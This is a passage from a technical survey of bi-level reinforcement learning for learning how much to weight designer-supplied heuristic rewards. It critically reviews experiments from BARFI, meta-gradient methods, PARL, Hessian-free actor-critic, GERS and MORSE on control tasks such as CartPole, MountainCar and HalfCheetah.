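Later work on bi-level reinforcement learning has mostly tried to weaken the conditions on the inner problem or avoid using $H$. *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) points out that PARL, another method based on implicit gradients, requires the inner problem to be strongly convex, meaning that it has a single optimum and its curvature stays above some positive constant. Discounted return does not have this property. The paper replaces the implicit gradient with a penalty on policies that are suboptimal under the inner reward.

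*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats reward shaping as one application, adds that the outer objective is well defined only if the inner problem has a unique best policy or all its best policies have the same primary return. A heuristic that gives equal reward to a useful route and a useless one violates this condition, because the outer objective's value then depends on which route the inner loop learns.

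An entropy term also helps here because it makes the best policy unique. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) uses one to derive an outer gradient for rewards with adjustable parameters. With an entropy term, the best policy has the same exponential form as in the two-action problem, with action values in place of immediate rewards. A program can then compute how the reward changes the action values, and from that how it changes the policy, without inverting a matrix.

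Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) build on this form in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*. They argue that methods using the Hessian do not scale and that penalty methods need too many samples. They prove that the number of samples their own algorithm needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$ for a target error $\epsilon$, so halving the error takes about four times as much data.

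## How BARFI performed with good and misleading heuristics

Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on four tasks, with helpful heuristics in some runs and misleading ones in others. It learned a good policy with both kinds. The naive sum did as well as BARFI or slightly better with helpful heuristics, but worse with misleading ones. In CartPole, the agent trained on the naive sum with a misleading heuristic dropped the pole almost at once.

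### Four tasks and their heuristics

| Task | Primary reward | Auxiliary rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 at the goal | Minus the squared distance to the goal; 50 at the centre; a distance reward with the wrong sign near the start |
| CartPole | 1 per step, up to 500 | $+5$ for agreeing with a good controller and $-1$ for disagreeing; the same with the signs reversed |
| MountainCar | 1 at the hilltop | 1 for pushing in the direction of motion; the car's speed |
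| HalfCheetah | Distance moved forward | A cost for the torque on the joints; four times that cost |

Gupta and colleagues do not specify CartPole's primary reward, but the top score of 500 fits the usual version shown here. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six motors, is the only one of the four tasks with continuous actions.

BARFI used REINFORCE in its inner loop. The comparison agents used either REINFORCE or an actor-critic method, each with either the naive sum or potential-based shaping. In the first three tasks, every policy was a linear function of fixed state features. Only HalfCheetah used neural network policies.

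The plots average 20 runs for the first three tasks (40 for the grid) and 15 for HalfCheetah. The main table of scores omits the number of runs. It also has a single row for the naive sum, with no indication of which of the two algorithms produced it.

### Scores in CartPole and MountainCar

| Task and heuristic | BARFI | Naive sum |
|---|---:|---:|
| CartPole, good advice | $487.2\pm9.4$ | $498.9\pm1.0$ |
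| CartPole, reversed advice | $475.5\pm15.5$ | $9.04\pm0.2$ |
| MountainCar, advice to push with the motion | $0.99\pm0.0$ | $0.99\pm0.0$ |
| MountainCar, bonus for speed | $0.90\pm0.1$ | $0.63\pm0.1$ |

(Potential-based shaping, which the same table covers, failed in every case except CartPole with reversed advice, where it scored 500.)

With good advice in CartPole, BARFI scored 11.7 points (about 2 percent) less than the naive sum. If the margins are standard errors, as in the HalfCheetah plots, this gap is only slightly larger than its standard error and could be due to chance. In MountainCar there was no gap.

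With reversed advice, the naive sum rewards dropping the pole more than balancing it. An agent that balances the pole by copying the controller gets $1-5=-4$ per step, or about $-397$ over 500 steps with $\gamma=0.99$. An agent that always does the opposite gets $1+1=2$ per step and drops the pole after about nine steps, for a total of about 17. If BARFI changed only the heuristic's weight, it would have to lower it from 1 to about 0.18 before copying the controller gave a higher return than dropping the pole.

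Gupta and colleagues describe BARFI as dismissing the misleading heuristic, but they do not report the weights it learned in CartPole. BARFI may have given the heuristic a weight near zero, or a negative weight that made it helpful.

These scores suggest that BARFI loses little when the heuristic is good and prevents a large loss when it is misleading. Suppose a designer has CartPole advice that is either right or exactly reversed. The naive sum has the higher expected score only if the designer is more than about 97.5 percent sure that the advice is right. But the designer can also train once on the naive sum and discard the heuristic if the score is 9. This check uses only the primary score, which BARFI also needs during training.

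In MountainCar, the undiscounted score is the share of episodes in which the car reaches the top. With the speed bonus, the naive agent failed in 37 percent of episodes and BARFI in 10 percent. The difference of 27 percentage points is roughly twice its standard error, so this is much weaker evidence than the CartPole result. The averages don't show whether every run failed occasionally or a few runs failed completely.

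The speed bonus can make the car stay in the valley because reaching the top ends the episode. Speed never exceeds 0.07 in the usual version of the task, but a car that swings back and forth at an average speed of 0.03 still collects a discounted total of about 3 if the episode is long enough, compared with 1 for reaching the top.

The advice to push with the motion has the same flaw, even though Gupta and colleagues call it well aligned. It gives a bonus of 1 per step, so a car that turns back just short of the top loses the final reward and a few bonuses but collects many more bonuses on the next swing. This heuristic is therefore also misspecified by the definition used for the centre bonus. The naive agent still reached the top in 99 percent of episodes, probably because a car that follows the advice at every step gets there without having to search for it. The score also gives full credit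 to a car that takes several unnecessary swings before it finishes.

### The weights BARFI learned on the grid

Gupta and colleagues published learning curves and maps of the learned weights for the grid. REINFORCE on the naive sum collected a lot of auxiliary reward from the centre bonus but failed the task because it learned to loop around the centre. BARFI gave the heuristic a negative weight there, which turned the bonus into a penalty.

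A penalty at the centre does no harm on this grid, because 34 of the 70 shortest routes to the goal go around the centre. The test therefore could not show whether BARFI would find the right size for a penalty in a state the agent has to cross.

Another experiment, with 40 runs, used a heuristic that was wrong in only part of the grid. Near the goal, the heuristic reward was minus the number of moves left to the goal, which encourages progress. Near the start, it was plus that number, so the agent gained by staying far from the goal. With $\gamma=0.99$, even a reward of 1 per step collected forever is worth 100, more than the roughly 93 from a direct route to the goal.

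BARFI learned a negative weight near the start, which cancelled the incentive to stay. According to Gupta and colleagues, the agent could still use the heuristic where it was right. This result shows most clearly why the weight should depend on the state, because a single weight for the whole grid would have to keep both parts of the heuristic or reverse both.

The map's scale runs from about $-0.3$ to 0.1, while the weight starts at 1 everywhere. BARFI therefore kept the good part of the heuristic at no more than about a tenth of its original strength. Some of that reduction may come from the penalty on the reward's parameters, which was above zero on the grid.

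The maps also omit the weight on the primary reward and the separate term $\phi_1$, showing only the heuristic's weight and the sum $r_p+\phi_3 r_{\text{aux}}$. BARFI could have learned to guide the agent mostly through $\phi_1$ rather than the heuristic. Running it with $\phi_3$ fixed at zero would have shown how much the heuristic contributed, but Gupta and colleagues did not report this test.

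In the reported results, the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ fell during training in all three tasks where BARFI could adjust it. The discount penalty should have this effect, and the agents kept performing well as it happened. But the inner loop always continues from the current policy, so the agent may have learned the task earlier, with a longer horizon. Testing whether the final blend is a good reward to learn from would require training a new agent on it from scratch.

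### A runner with a high cost for effort

The HalfCheetah test changed only the size of the heuristic. The standard reward for this task is forward progress minus a small penalty for torque. Gupta and colleagues treated progress as the primary reward and the torque penalty as the auxiliary reward. All the methods appeared to learn with the normal penalty, but only BARFI and its unrolled version made progress when the penalty was four times as large.

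A likely reason is that an untrained runner moves its joints a lot and gets almost nowhere. When the torque penalty is large, the quickest way to raise the reward is to move less, so the agent learns to stand still, like the cars that did best by staying parked.

The learning problem was easier for BARFI here than on the grid, because it had only two numbers to learn and a weight of 0.25 on the torque cost restores the normal reward exactly. Someone could find a suitable weight by hand after trying a few values. With a step size of 0.0025, BARFI would need at least about 300 outer updates to move the weight from 1 to 0.25, or about 900 episodes at three fresh episodes per update. Gupta and colleagues do not report the weight BARFI reached, and a weight well above 0.25 may have been enough.

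Treating the torque cost as a heuristic also changes the task. If the designer cares about energy or motor wear, low torque is a goal and not just guidance, like low fuel use in the driving rewards. The outer loop scores only forward progress, so it rewards saving torque only when this makes the robot run further. A designer who wants an efficient runner would have to include the torque cost in $r_p$ and again choose its weight by hand.

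The result shows that BARFI's approximate gradient can work with a neural network and continuous actions, but the network was small and the competing methods were weak by the standards of 2023. REINFORCE reached acceptable performance only after Gupta and colleagues subtracted a running average of its returns. They did not compare BARFI with PPO or soft actor-critic, which researchers commonly use for this kind of task.

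### Sensitivity and tuning

When Gupta and colleagues varied BARFI's penalties on the 25-square grid with the centre bonus, the average return stayed between about 91 and 98 out of 100. But their plots show that it ranged from around 20 to nearly 100 as one of the step sizes changed. A poor step size can therefore lose the agent most of its score, even on a grid this small.

The researchers usually chose settings by testing each value with about ten runs, then narrowing the ranges and running more. For BARFI, they list one set of settings per task rather than one per heuristic. If they used the same set throughout, BARFI handled both good and misleading heuristics in CartPole without separate tuning. The comparison methods also had tuned settings.

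The experiments took 15 to 16 CPU years. The grid and CartPole used about three each, MountainCar about four, and HalfCheetah five to six. These totals cover all the methods and the search for settings, so they do not measure how much computation a single BARFI run needs.

### What the tests leave open

None of the comparison agents trained on the primary reward alone, so the experiments cannot show that BARFI learns faster than an agent with no heuristic. BARFI's score of 475.5 with reversed advice is far above 9.04, but an agent that never received the advice might have done just as well. This is quite likely in CartPole, because the primary reward is dense and REINFORCE can learn from it without a heuristic.

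The CartPole heuristics are also unusually simple. The good advice amounts to a complete solution, and the reversed advice contains the same information, which a negative weight can fully recover. Most real heuristics are vaguer, more like a bonus for speed or a distance reward that is wrong in some places. With the speed bonus, BARFI's advantage was smaller and less certain.

None of the tests combined a rare primary reward with a heuristic that keeps the agent from ever earning it. In that case, the outer loop would have nothing to learn from. In CartPole, even an untrained agent earns some primary reward, and it earns more in longer episodes. On a small grid, an untrained agent can reach the goal by wandering if the episodes are long enough. In MountainCar, the reward is rare for an untrained agent, but both heuristics encourage the car to build up speed, and even the naive agent with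 the speed bonus reached the top in 63 percent of episodes.

A harder test would reward the car in MountainCar for pushing against its motion. An agent trained on the naive sum would then brake on every swing and stay in the valley. BARFI starts from that sum, so it would probably fail too. This is a prediction from the algorithm, not a published result. Starting the heuristic's weight at zero would prevent this failure, but then a good heuristic could not help the agent reach its first success.

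### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments or a critique of their results. Later criticism of methods like BARFI has mostly concerned the Hessian and the number of samples they need.

Several later papers also train the agent on one reward and judge the result by another. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* recommends this for rewards that are sparse or partly incorrect. In *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, the agent trains on the original reward plus an adjustable one, and the outer loop scores the agent on the original. But these formulations do not start from a designer's heuristic, so even a successful test of their algorithms would not show how well BARFI separates good heuristics from misleading ones.

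The closest later comparison is in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), which introduces HEPO, another method for combining task and heuristic rewards. Its experiments fill several gaps in BARFI's. They use PPO on two suites of simulated robot tasks, Isaac and Bi-Dex, with the heuristics that came with those benchmarks. The comparison agents include ones trained on the task reward alone, the heuristic alone, and a weighted sum of the two. The paper includes the task-only agent because a method that uses heuristics should ideally beat it.

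## Updating the weights while the policy is still learning

BARFI's formula for the outer gradient assumes that the policy has finished training on the current blend, but BARFI changes the blend after only a few inner updates. Meta-gradient methods don't need this assumption. They update the policy once or a few times on the blended reward, then calculate how a slightly different blend would have changed those updates and, as a result, the primary return.

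### Looking one update ahead

One inner update with step size $\alpha$ changes the policy parameters from $\theta$ to

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\Delta(\theta,\phi),$$

where $\Delta$ is again the policy gradient on the blend. If the program treats the old parameters $\theta$ as fixed, a small change in $\phi$ affects $\theta'$ only through $A=\partial\Delta/\partial\phi$. The effect on the primary return is therefore

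$$\frac{dJ(\theta')}{d\phi}=\alpha\,v(\theta')\,A(\theta,\phi),$$

where $v(\theta')$ is the primary policy gradient at the updated policy.

As in BARFI, a heuristic's weight rises when the heuristic's policy gradient points in broadly the same direction as the primary reward's, and falls when the two conflict. Unlike BARFI's formula, this one contains no Hessian.

In the two-action problem, the implicit formula gave $+0.16$ for the naive sum and a policy that took the good action 88 percent of the time, and this has the wrong sign. For the same policy, the one-step formula with $\alpha=1$ gives $0.13\times(-0.21)$, or about $-0.03$, which correctly lowers the weight of the misleading bonus. The one-step gradient is negative for every policy in this problem, but it is much smaller in magnitude than the gradient after convergence, $-0.39$, because it counts the effect of only one update.

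### Learning a reward from scratch

In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis applied gradients to the optimal reward problem in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Their agent chose actions by searching ahead with a model of the environment. The reward was a parameter of that search, so they could differentiate the agent's choices with respect to the reward and adjust it step by step. Bahrpeyma notes that the method has convergence guarantees. The method avoids testing every candidate reward, but the planner is fixed, so only the reward improves with experience.

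In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) extended the idea to agents whose policy also learns. Their agent trains on the game's own reward plus a small multiple of an intrinsic reward, which a second neural network computes from the state and action. This network starts with random parameters, which the program adjusts with the one-step formula after each policy update.

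The formula uses $v$ at the updated policy, which would normally require a new episode. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the episode that produced the update and correct for the mismatch by dividing by the old policy's probability of each action. This halves the number of episodes per iteration.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari games with A2C, using five runs of 50 million steps per game, and on a few simulated robots with PPO. Performance improved in most of these tasks. In the Atari comparison, they plotted the best results from a search over six scales for the intrinsic reward and four values of another setting, while the A2C agent without the learned reward kept its standard settings. Some of the gain may therefore come from picking the best of many runs.

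They also chose games that A2C could already play well, so the tests don't cover tasks where the agent rarely earns primary reward. A designer's heuristic could help there, but this method doesn't use one.

### Learning how much to trust a heuristic

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a heuristic the designer supplies and learn how much weight it deserves. The agent trains on

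$$\tilde r(s,a)=r_p(s,a)+z_\phi(s,a)\,r_{\text{aux}}(s,a),$$

where $z_\phi$ is a neural network whose output starts close to 1, the naive sum. BARFI's weight on the heuristic depends only on the state, but this one can also differ between actions. On the other hand, there is no separate learned term like BARFI's $\phi_1$, so the blend cannot add guidance where the heuristic is zero.

Hu and colleagues prove that the outer gradient is

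$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi}=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\nabla_\phi\ln\pi(a\mid s)\;Q^\pi(s,a)\right],$$

with $Q^\pi$ the action value under the primary reward. This is the usual policy gradient with the derivative taken with respect to $\phi$ instead of $\theta$. The difficulty is that the policy depends on $\phi$ only through its training. They propose three approximations.

*Explicit mapping* gives the policy network the heuristic's weight in the current state as an extra input. The program can then differentiate the action probabilities with respect to the weight, and the weight with respect to $\phi$. This method needs the least computation, but it assumes that changing the input weight changes the network's output in the same way as training on the new weight would. This assumption is doubtful early in training, because the network has been trained on few different weights for any one state.

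*Meta-gradient learning* uses the one-step formula and treats the old policy as independent of $\phi$. With $n$ policy parameters and $m$ weight parameters, multiplying the terms in the right order makes the computation per sampled move grow with $n+m$ instead of $nm$. For two networks of 1,000 parameters each, $n+m$ is 2,000, while $nm$ is a million.

*Incremental meta-gradient learning* treats the old policy as also depending on $\phi$, since earlier weights shaped it. The program keeps a running derivative of $\theta$ with respect to $\phi$ and updates it in every round by the same rule as unrolled BARFI, but it never resets the derivative and doesn't have to store past policies. The method treats all past versions of $\phi$ as one variable, which is reasonable only if $\phi$ changes slowly. It also requires $H$, and Hu and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with the cube of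 the number of policy parameters. For the simulated humanoid, their largest task, they used a smaller policy network and left $H$ out of the calculation.

### Helpful, harmful and random heuristics

The main tests used a cart-pole task with a penalty of 1 for dropping the pole, no other primary reward and at most 200 steps per episode. The helpful heuristic gave 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. The harmful one gave $-0.1$ for pushes that reduced the lean, and the random one gave values between $-1$ and 1. Hu and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 1.2 million steps and averaged 20 runs. The table shows roughly how many steps the pole stayed up.

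| Heuristic and method | Adjustable force | Two fixed pushes |
|---|---|---|
| No heuristic, PPO alone | 180 | 170 |
| Helpful, all three methods | Close to PPO alone | Almost 200 |
| Harmful, explicit mapping | 130 | Not stated |
| Harmful, both meta-gradient methods | 180 | Above 170 |
| Random, best result | 170 | 150 |

With the helpful heuristic, the naive sum did about as well as the learned weights. When the agent could adjust its force, the two meta-gradient methods raised the average weight from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8. With the harmful heuristic, both the naive sum and the learned potential that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 scored low throughout training. The new methods learned negative weights, which turned the penalty for good pushes into a reward.

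The random heuristic was harder to correct because similar situations could have opposite rewards, and the weight network had to tell them apart. The learned weights still scored higher than the naive sum but lower than PPO with no heuristic, so discarding this heuristic would have worked better than learning how to weight it.

The harmful and random tests also depended on a higher learning rate for the weight network, which Hu and colleagues set 50 times higher than in the helpful test so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer might not know to raise the rate without already knowing that the heuristic is probably bad. A fairer test of adaptation would use one learning rate for all three heuristics.

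Hu and colleagues also ran a more convincing follow-up experiment, in which they kept the weights they had learned for the harmful heuristic and trained new policies on the resulting blend. These policies learned faster than in the first test and ended up better than PPO without a heuristic. So the final blend was a good reward to learn from, which the published BARFI experiments did not establish.

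They also replaced the weight network with a single number. When the force was adjustable, this simpler method learned faster and better than all the others with both the helpful and the harmful heuristics. That makes sense, because each heuristic was either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, and one number is easier to learn than a function.

A single weight did worse when the heuristic rewarded good pushes if the pole leaned right but penalized them if it leaned left, and the state-dependent methods performed best in this case. The explicit-mapping weights changed greatly with both the pole's angle and the cart's position. Only the angle determined whether the heuristic was right, so the changes with position were either noise or some other kind of guidance for the agent.

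The remaining tests used five simulated robots, with each robot's standard reward as the primary reward and a heuristic that favoured low torque. On the hopper, the two meta-gradient methods scored far higher than the naive sum, the learned potential and RCPO, an algorithm that treats a limit on torque as a constraint. Torque fell and then rose during training, which suggests that the method used the heuristic until it began to hurt the primary return. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may be below the state of the art because the heuristic makes the tasks harder. The robot tests are therefore evidence that learned weights limit the damage from a poor heuristic, but they don't show whether the heuristic was worth including.

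### Heuristics that pay off late

A method that looks only one update ahead can undervalue anything whose benefits take longer to appear. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in programs that tune learning rates during training.

Their simplest test was to minimize a function of 1,000 variables, much steeper in some directions than in others, using noisy gradients. They chose one schedule of learning rates and momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) to minimize the loss after 250 steps, and a greedy schedule to minimize the loss at the next step. The first ended with a loss of 4.25 and the greedy one with 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best constant settings.

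The greedy schedule cuts the learning rate early because smaller steps immediately reduce the noise in the steep directions. The steps are then too small to make much progress in the flat directions, where most of the remaining improvement lies. Without noise, the greedy schedule performed as well as the long-term one.

The same thing happened with a neural network that learned to recognize handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the network's training loss was more than a thousand times as high with a schedule tuned over 100 steps as with one tuned over all 20,000. But tuning over a longer horizon takes more computation. Wu and colleagues point out that tuning can take thousands of outer updates, each of which has to run through the whole inner training.

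Their experiments did not involve rewards, but a small example shows how a similar bias could affect a heuristic. Suppose an agent can take a prize worth 1 or fetch a key to a room with a prize worth 10. It fetches the key with probability $p$, and once it has the key, it manages to open the door with probability $q$. Ignoring discounting, its primary return is

$$J=(1-p)+10\,p\,q.$$

A heuristic rewards the agent for fetching the key. At first $q=0.05$, so fetching the key earns 0.5 on average, while the small prize earns 1. Fetching the key more often therefore lowers the primary return, and a one-step meta-gradient lowers the heuristic's weight until $q$ exceeds 0.1.

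But the agent gets better at opening the door only by practising, and it can practise only when it has the key. As the weight falls, $p$ falls too, so $q$ improves more slowly. If the heuristic had kept its full weight until $q$ reached 0.9, the key would have been worth 9. Instead, the program removes a good heuristic because the agent has not yet learned to benefit from it.

Incremental meta-gradient learning does not necessarily solve this, even though it carries earlier effects forward. Its derivative treats each batch of sampled moves as fixed, so it leaves out the relevant effect of a higher weight, which is to bring the agent to the door more often.

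A simple precaution is to start with the heuristic at full weight and change the weight slowly, so that the agent has time to practise. But a harmful heuristic then keeps its influence for longer. The learning rate that Hu and colleagues raised for their harmful heuristic controls this trade-off.

### When the outer data depend on the policy

So far, the outer loop has scored the policy with a fixed primary reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the agent's runs, and the program fits a reward model to their choices and trains the policy on that model. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a bi-level problem. The inner loop trains a policy on a reward with parameters $\nu$, and the outer loop scores $\nu$ by how well the reward predicts people's choices between that policy's runs.

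A change in $\nu$ alters the predictions, but it also alters the policy and therefore the runs that people compare. If $U_\nu(\tau)$ is the outer score for the data $\tau$ that the policy generates, the outer gradient is

$$\mathbb E_\tau\left[U_\nu(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\nu\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]+\mathbb E_\tau\left[\nabla_\nu U_\nu(\tau)\right].$$

The first term captures the change in the data, and the second improves the predictions on the existing data. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the usual RLHF procedure accounts for only the second. When $U$ is a fixed primary return, as in BARFI, the second term is zero and the first is the whole outer gradient.

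Including the first term makes the gradient correct for this objective, but the objective favors policies whose runs are easy to compare. If one action always leads to the same decent outcome, people choose between identical runs at random, and the best possible prediction score is $\ln 0.5$, or about $-0.69$. If another action succeeds or fails with equal probability, half the pairs contain one success and one failure. The reward can predict people's choices in those pairs almost perfectly, so the average score is about $-0.35$. The outer loop therefore pushes the policy toward the unreliable action even if people would rather have the steady one, because they never see the two side by side. This example follows from the formula; Chakraborty and colleagues did not report this failure.

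They prove that the average squared size of the outer gradient, over $T$ outer updates, shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. The method thus approaches a stationary point, where the outer gradient is zero, but this point may be only a local optimum. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that rewards and policies change smoothly with their parameters. It also assumes exact gradients and second derivatives, which a real program would have to estimate from samples.

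The strongest assumptions concern the inner problem. It must have a single optimum and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared gradient to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap to the best value, so the gradient cannot vanish at a poor policy. The eigenvalues of $H$ must also stay away from zero. Even the two-action problem violates this eigenvalue condition, because under the naive sum with the entropy term, $H$ passes through zero when the policy takes the good action about 74 percent of the time.

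Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated walker and on robot arms that had to open a door or press a button. Simulated teachers compared examples of the agent's behavior using the true reward, with some mistakes and short-sightedness added to imitate people. Over five runs per task, the algorithm performed nearly as well as an agent trained directly on the true reward. It needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than existing methods, which supports the idea that accounting for the change in data helps even where the proof's assumptions do not hold.

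### Replacing the Hessian with a second policy

The PARL algorithm still has to invert $H$. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by training two policies at once. The first, $\pi$, maximizes the blended return. The second, $\pi_w$, maximizes the blended return plus a small multiple $w$ of the outer objective. With the primary return as the outer objective and a single heuristic weight, the outer gradient is approximately

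$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi}\approx\frac{J_{\text{aux}}(\pi_w)-J_{\text{aux}}(\pi)}{w},$$

where $J_{\text{aux}}$ is a policy's return on the heuristic alone. If a slight push toward the task makes the agent collect more heuristic reward, the heuristic agrees with the task and its weight should rise.

In the two-action problem with the naive sum, the first policy takes the good action 26.9 percent of the time and collects an average heuristic reward of 1.462. With $w=0.1$, the second policy takes it 28.9 percent of the time and collects 1.422. The estimate is $-0.040/0.1=-0.40$, close to the true gradient of $-0.39$. A smaller $w$ makes the estimate more accurate, but dividing by it magnifies sampling noise. Dividing by $w=0.01$ multiplies any error in the difference between the two returns by 100.

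In every iteration, the algorithm samples a move from each policy and updates both policies, their critics and the blend, without a separate inner loop. The blend changes in smaller steps than the policies so that they can adapt to each change. Over time, $w$ and the weight of an entropy term in the inner objective shrink toward zero.

The entropy term also determines which policy training approaches when several are equally good. As the term's weight shrinks, the trained policy approaches the one with the highest entropy among the best policies, which the paper proves is unique. If the blend gives equal reward to a useful route and a useless one of the same length, this policy takes each route half the time, so the outer score has a definite value.

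Even with a definite value, the outer objective may not be smooth. Without entropy, the objective in the two-action problem still jumps at $\phi=0.5$, so the naive sum at $\phi=1$ is a stationary point even though the agent never takes the good action there. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that $H$ is invertible for every policy, with or without entropy. In practice, the algorithm might still lower $\phi$ below 0.5 while the entropy term is large.

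For the original problem without entropy, the paper proves that the smallest squared outer gradient so far shrinks roughly as $k^{-1/10}$ after $k$ iterations, so halving it can take about a thousand times as many iterations. If the entropy weight stays fixed, the rate improves to $k^{-1/3}$ and halving takes eight times as many, but the algorithm then solves a slightly different problem. Under the schedule in the first proof, the entropy weight falls by only half over the first million iterations.

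Another assumption is that every state has some chance of being the first state of an episode. This removes much of the difficulty of sparse rewards. On the five-by-five grid, some episodes would begin beside the goal, so even an untrained agent would regularly reach it. BARFI's grid task does not meet this condition, because every episode starts in the same corner.

The first experiment in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* used a ten-by-ten grid. The outer loop chose where to put the goal, and the agent received a penalty equal to its distance from the goal. The outer objective favoured a goal near the centre and a policy that tended to move down and right. The algorithm reached a better value than both a version with a separate inner loop and one that estimated the outer gradient by retraining on slightly different rewards. It also beat versions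 with a large or small fixed entropy weight, which suggests that shrinking the weight helped.

Another comparison method used only the reward's direct effect on the outer objective, ignoring its effect on the policy, and got stuck at a worse solution. This shortcut would fail completely for learning a heuristic's weight, because the weight affects the primary return only through the policy.

The second experiment trained a small language model to write cheerful tweets. A rule-based sentiment scorer, instead of human judges, chose the more positive of two tweets. The reward model and the language model were both four-layer neural networks. The algorithm produced more positive tweets than standard RLHF, which trains the reward model first and then keeps it fixed. But this experiment set the entropy weight to zero, so it did not test gradually reducing that weight, which the main theorem depends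 on.

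## Choosing the blend by search or by constraint

A program can set the weights without calculating how they affect training. It can search by training policies on many blends and keeping the blends that score well on the task, as Singh and colleagues did with 54,000 candidate rewards. It can also train a second policy for comparison and raise the weight of the primary reward whenever the main policy does worse on the task than the second.

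### Searching with an evolution strategy

A search needs only one number per candidate, the trained policy's score. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed GERS for cases where the developer can get only this score. Their example is an agent that looks for weaknesses in computer networks. The developer can record every step in a test network, but a client who runs the agent on a private copy of its own network may report only a score. BARFI could not use that score alone, because its outer loop computes a policy gradient from the states and actions that produced the score.

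GERS trains the agent on

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r_p(s,a)+\sum_i\nu_i\,f_i(s,a),$$

where each feature $f_i$ is one normalized number from the robot's state or action and $\nu_i$ is its weight. There is no human heuristic, so the search has to find out for itself which features are worth rewarding.

The outer loop uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and adjusts the distribution's centre and spread. Each generation has four steps.

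1. The program draws 60 sets of weights.
2. It trains a policy on each blend with PPO for 81,920 steps, always from the same starting policy.
3. It scores each policy on the primary reward, using four episodes in each of 25 validation environments.
4. It moves the distribution toward the weights that ranked highest, and the best-scoring policy becomes the next starting policy.

Usaratniwart and colleagues tested GERS on four simulated robots. The GERS agent trained only under standard physics, while the validation and test environments changed two physical quantities, such as mass and friction, to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. They compared it with a PPO agent trained under standard physics and an agent trained with domain randomization, which here meant training directly on the standard environment and all 25 validation environments. The table gives average returns in 100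 unseen environments over five runs.

| Task | PPO | Domain randomization | GERS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for eight comparisons, which lowered the threshold to 0.00625. With five runs per method, none could have been, because the smallest p-value the test can produce is $2/252$, or 0.0079. GERS reached that minimum against PPO on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, where every GERS run beat every PPO run.

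The cause of the improvement is less clear. GERS keeps the best of 60 policies by validation score in each generation, and the PPO agent never uses those scores. This selection might have raised the test results even if all 60 policies had trained on the original reward. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

A full search takes 100 generations of 60 candidates, or 6,000 short training runs. These runs use about 492 million training steps, on top of 30 million for the first starting policy, while domain randomization uses 50 million. The search also takes 600,000 validation episodes. Running the candidates in parallel saves time but not computation. The distribution was still wide at the end of the search. Usaratniwart and colleagues attribute this mainly to the short training runs, which make the ranking of candidates unreliable. Longer runs would take more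 computation and could overfit the policies to the training environment.

### Jumping to new weights

A search needs far fewer training runs if it is combined with gradient updates. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in MORSE, a method for tasks with several heuristics. The designer supplies the heuristics and a test of whether an episode succeeded. A neural network gives each reward a weight that can depend on the state, and the outer loop adjusts this network with the same kind of implicit gradient as BARFI.

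The gradient can only improve the weights locally. To see how much this matters, Xie and colleagues trained one policy on each of about 100 random weightings for a simulated walker. Their success rates formed a surface with many separate peaks, but with only one training run per weighting, some of the peaks may be due to chance.

MORSE therefore checks at fixed intervals whether the success rate $P$ has stopped improving. If it has, MORSE jumps to new weights with probability $1-P$. For example, if the policy succeeds in 30 percent of episodes, the probability of a jump is 70 percent.

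The program chooses the new weights from random candidates, favouring those least like the weights it has tried. It measures this difference with random network distillation, which uses two networks. The first has fixed random parameters, and the second learns to predict the first's output for the weights tried so far. A large prediction error suggests that a candidate is unlike those weights. After a jump, the program also resets the policy so that it explores again.

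In a test on CartPole, the jumps helped when the primary reward was rare. The agent had to balance the pole while moving the cart to the right, and received its task reward only at the end of a 100-step episode. One of the three heuristics penalized pushes that agreed with a good controller. With REINFORCE in the inner loop and five Neumann passes, as in BARFI, the gradient alone reached a success rate of 30 percent over ten runs. Resetting the weights to random values after every five gradient updates raised this to 50 percent, about the same as the best weights from a grid search.

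Xie and colleagues then tested the timing of the jumps on 30 artificial functions of two weights, with values between 0 and 1. The gradient alone reached an average of 0.66. Jumping at fixed intervals lowered the average to 0.50 because the program kept abandoning good weights, while MORSE's rule raised it to 0.87. Choosing the new weights at random instead of by familiarity still gave 0.84, so most of the gain came from jumping at the right time.

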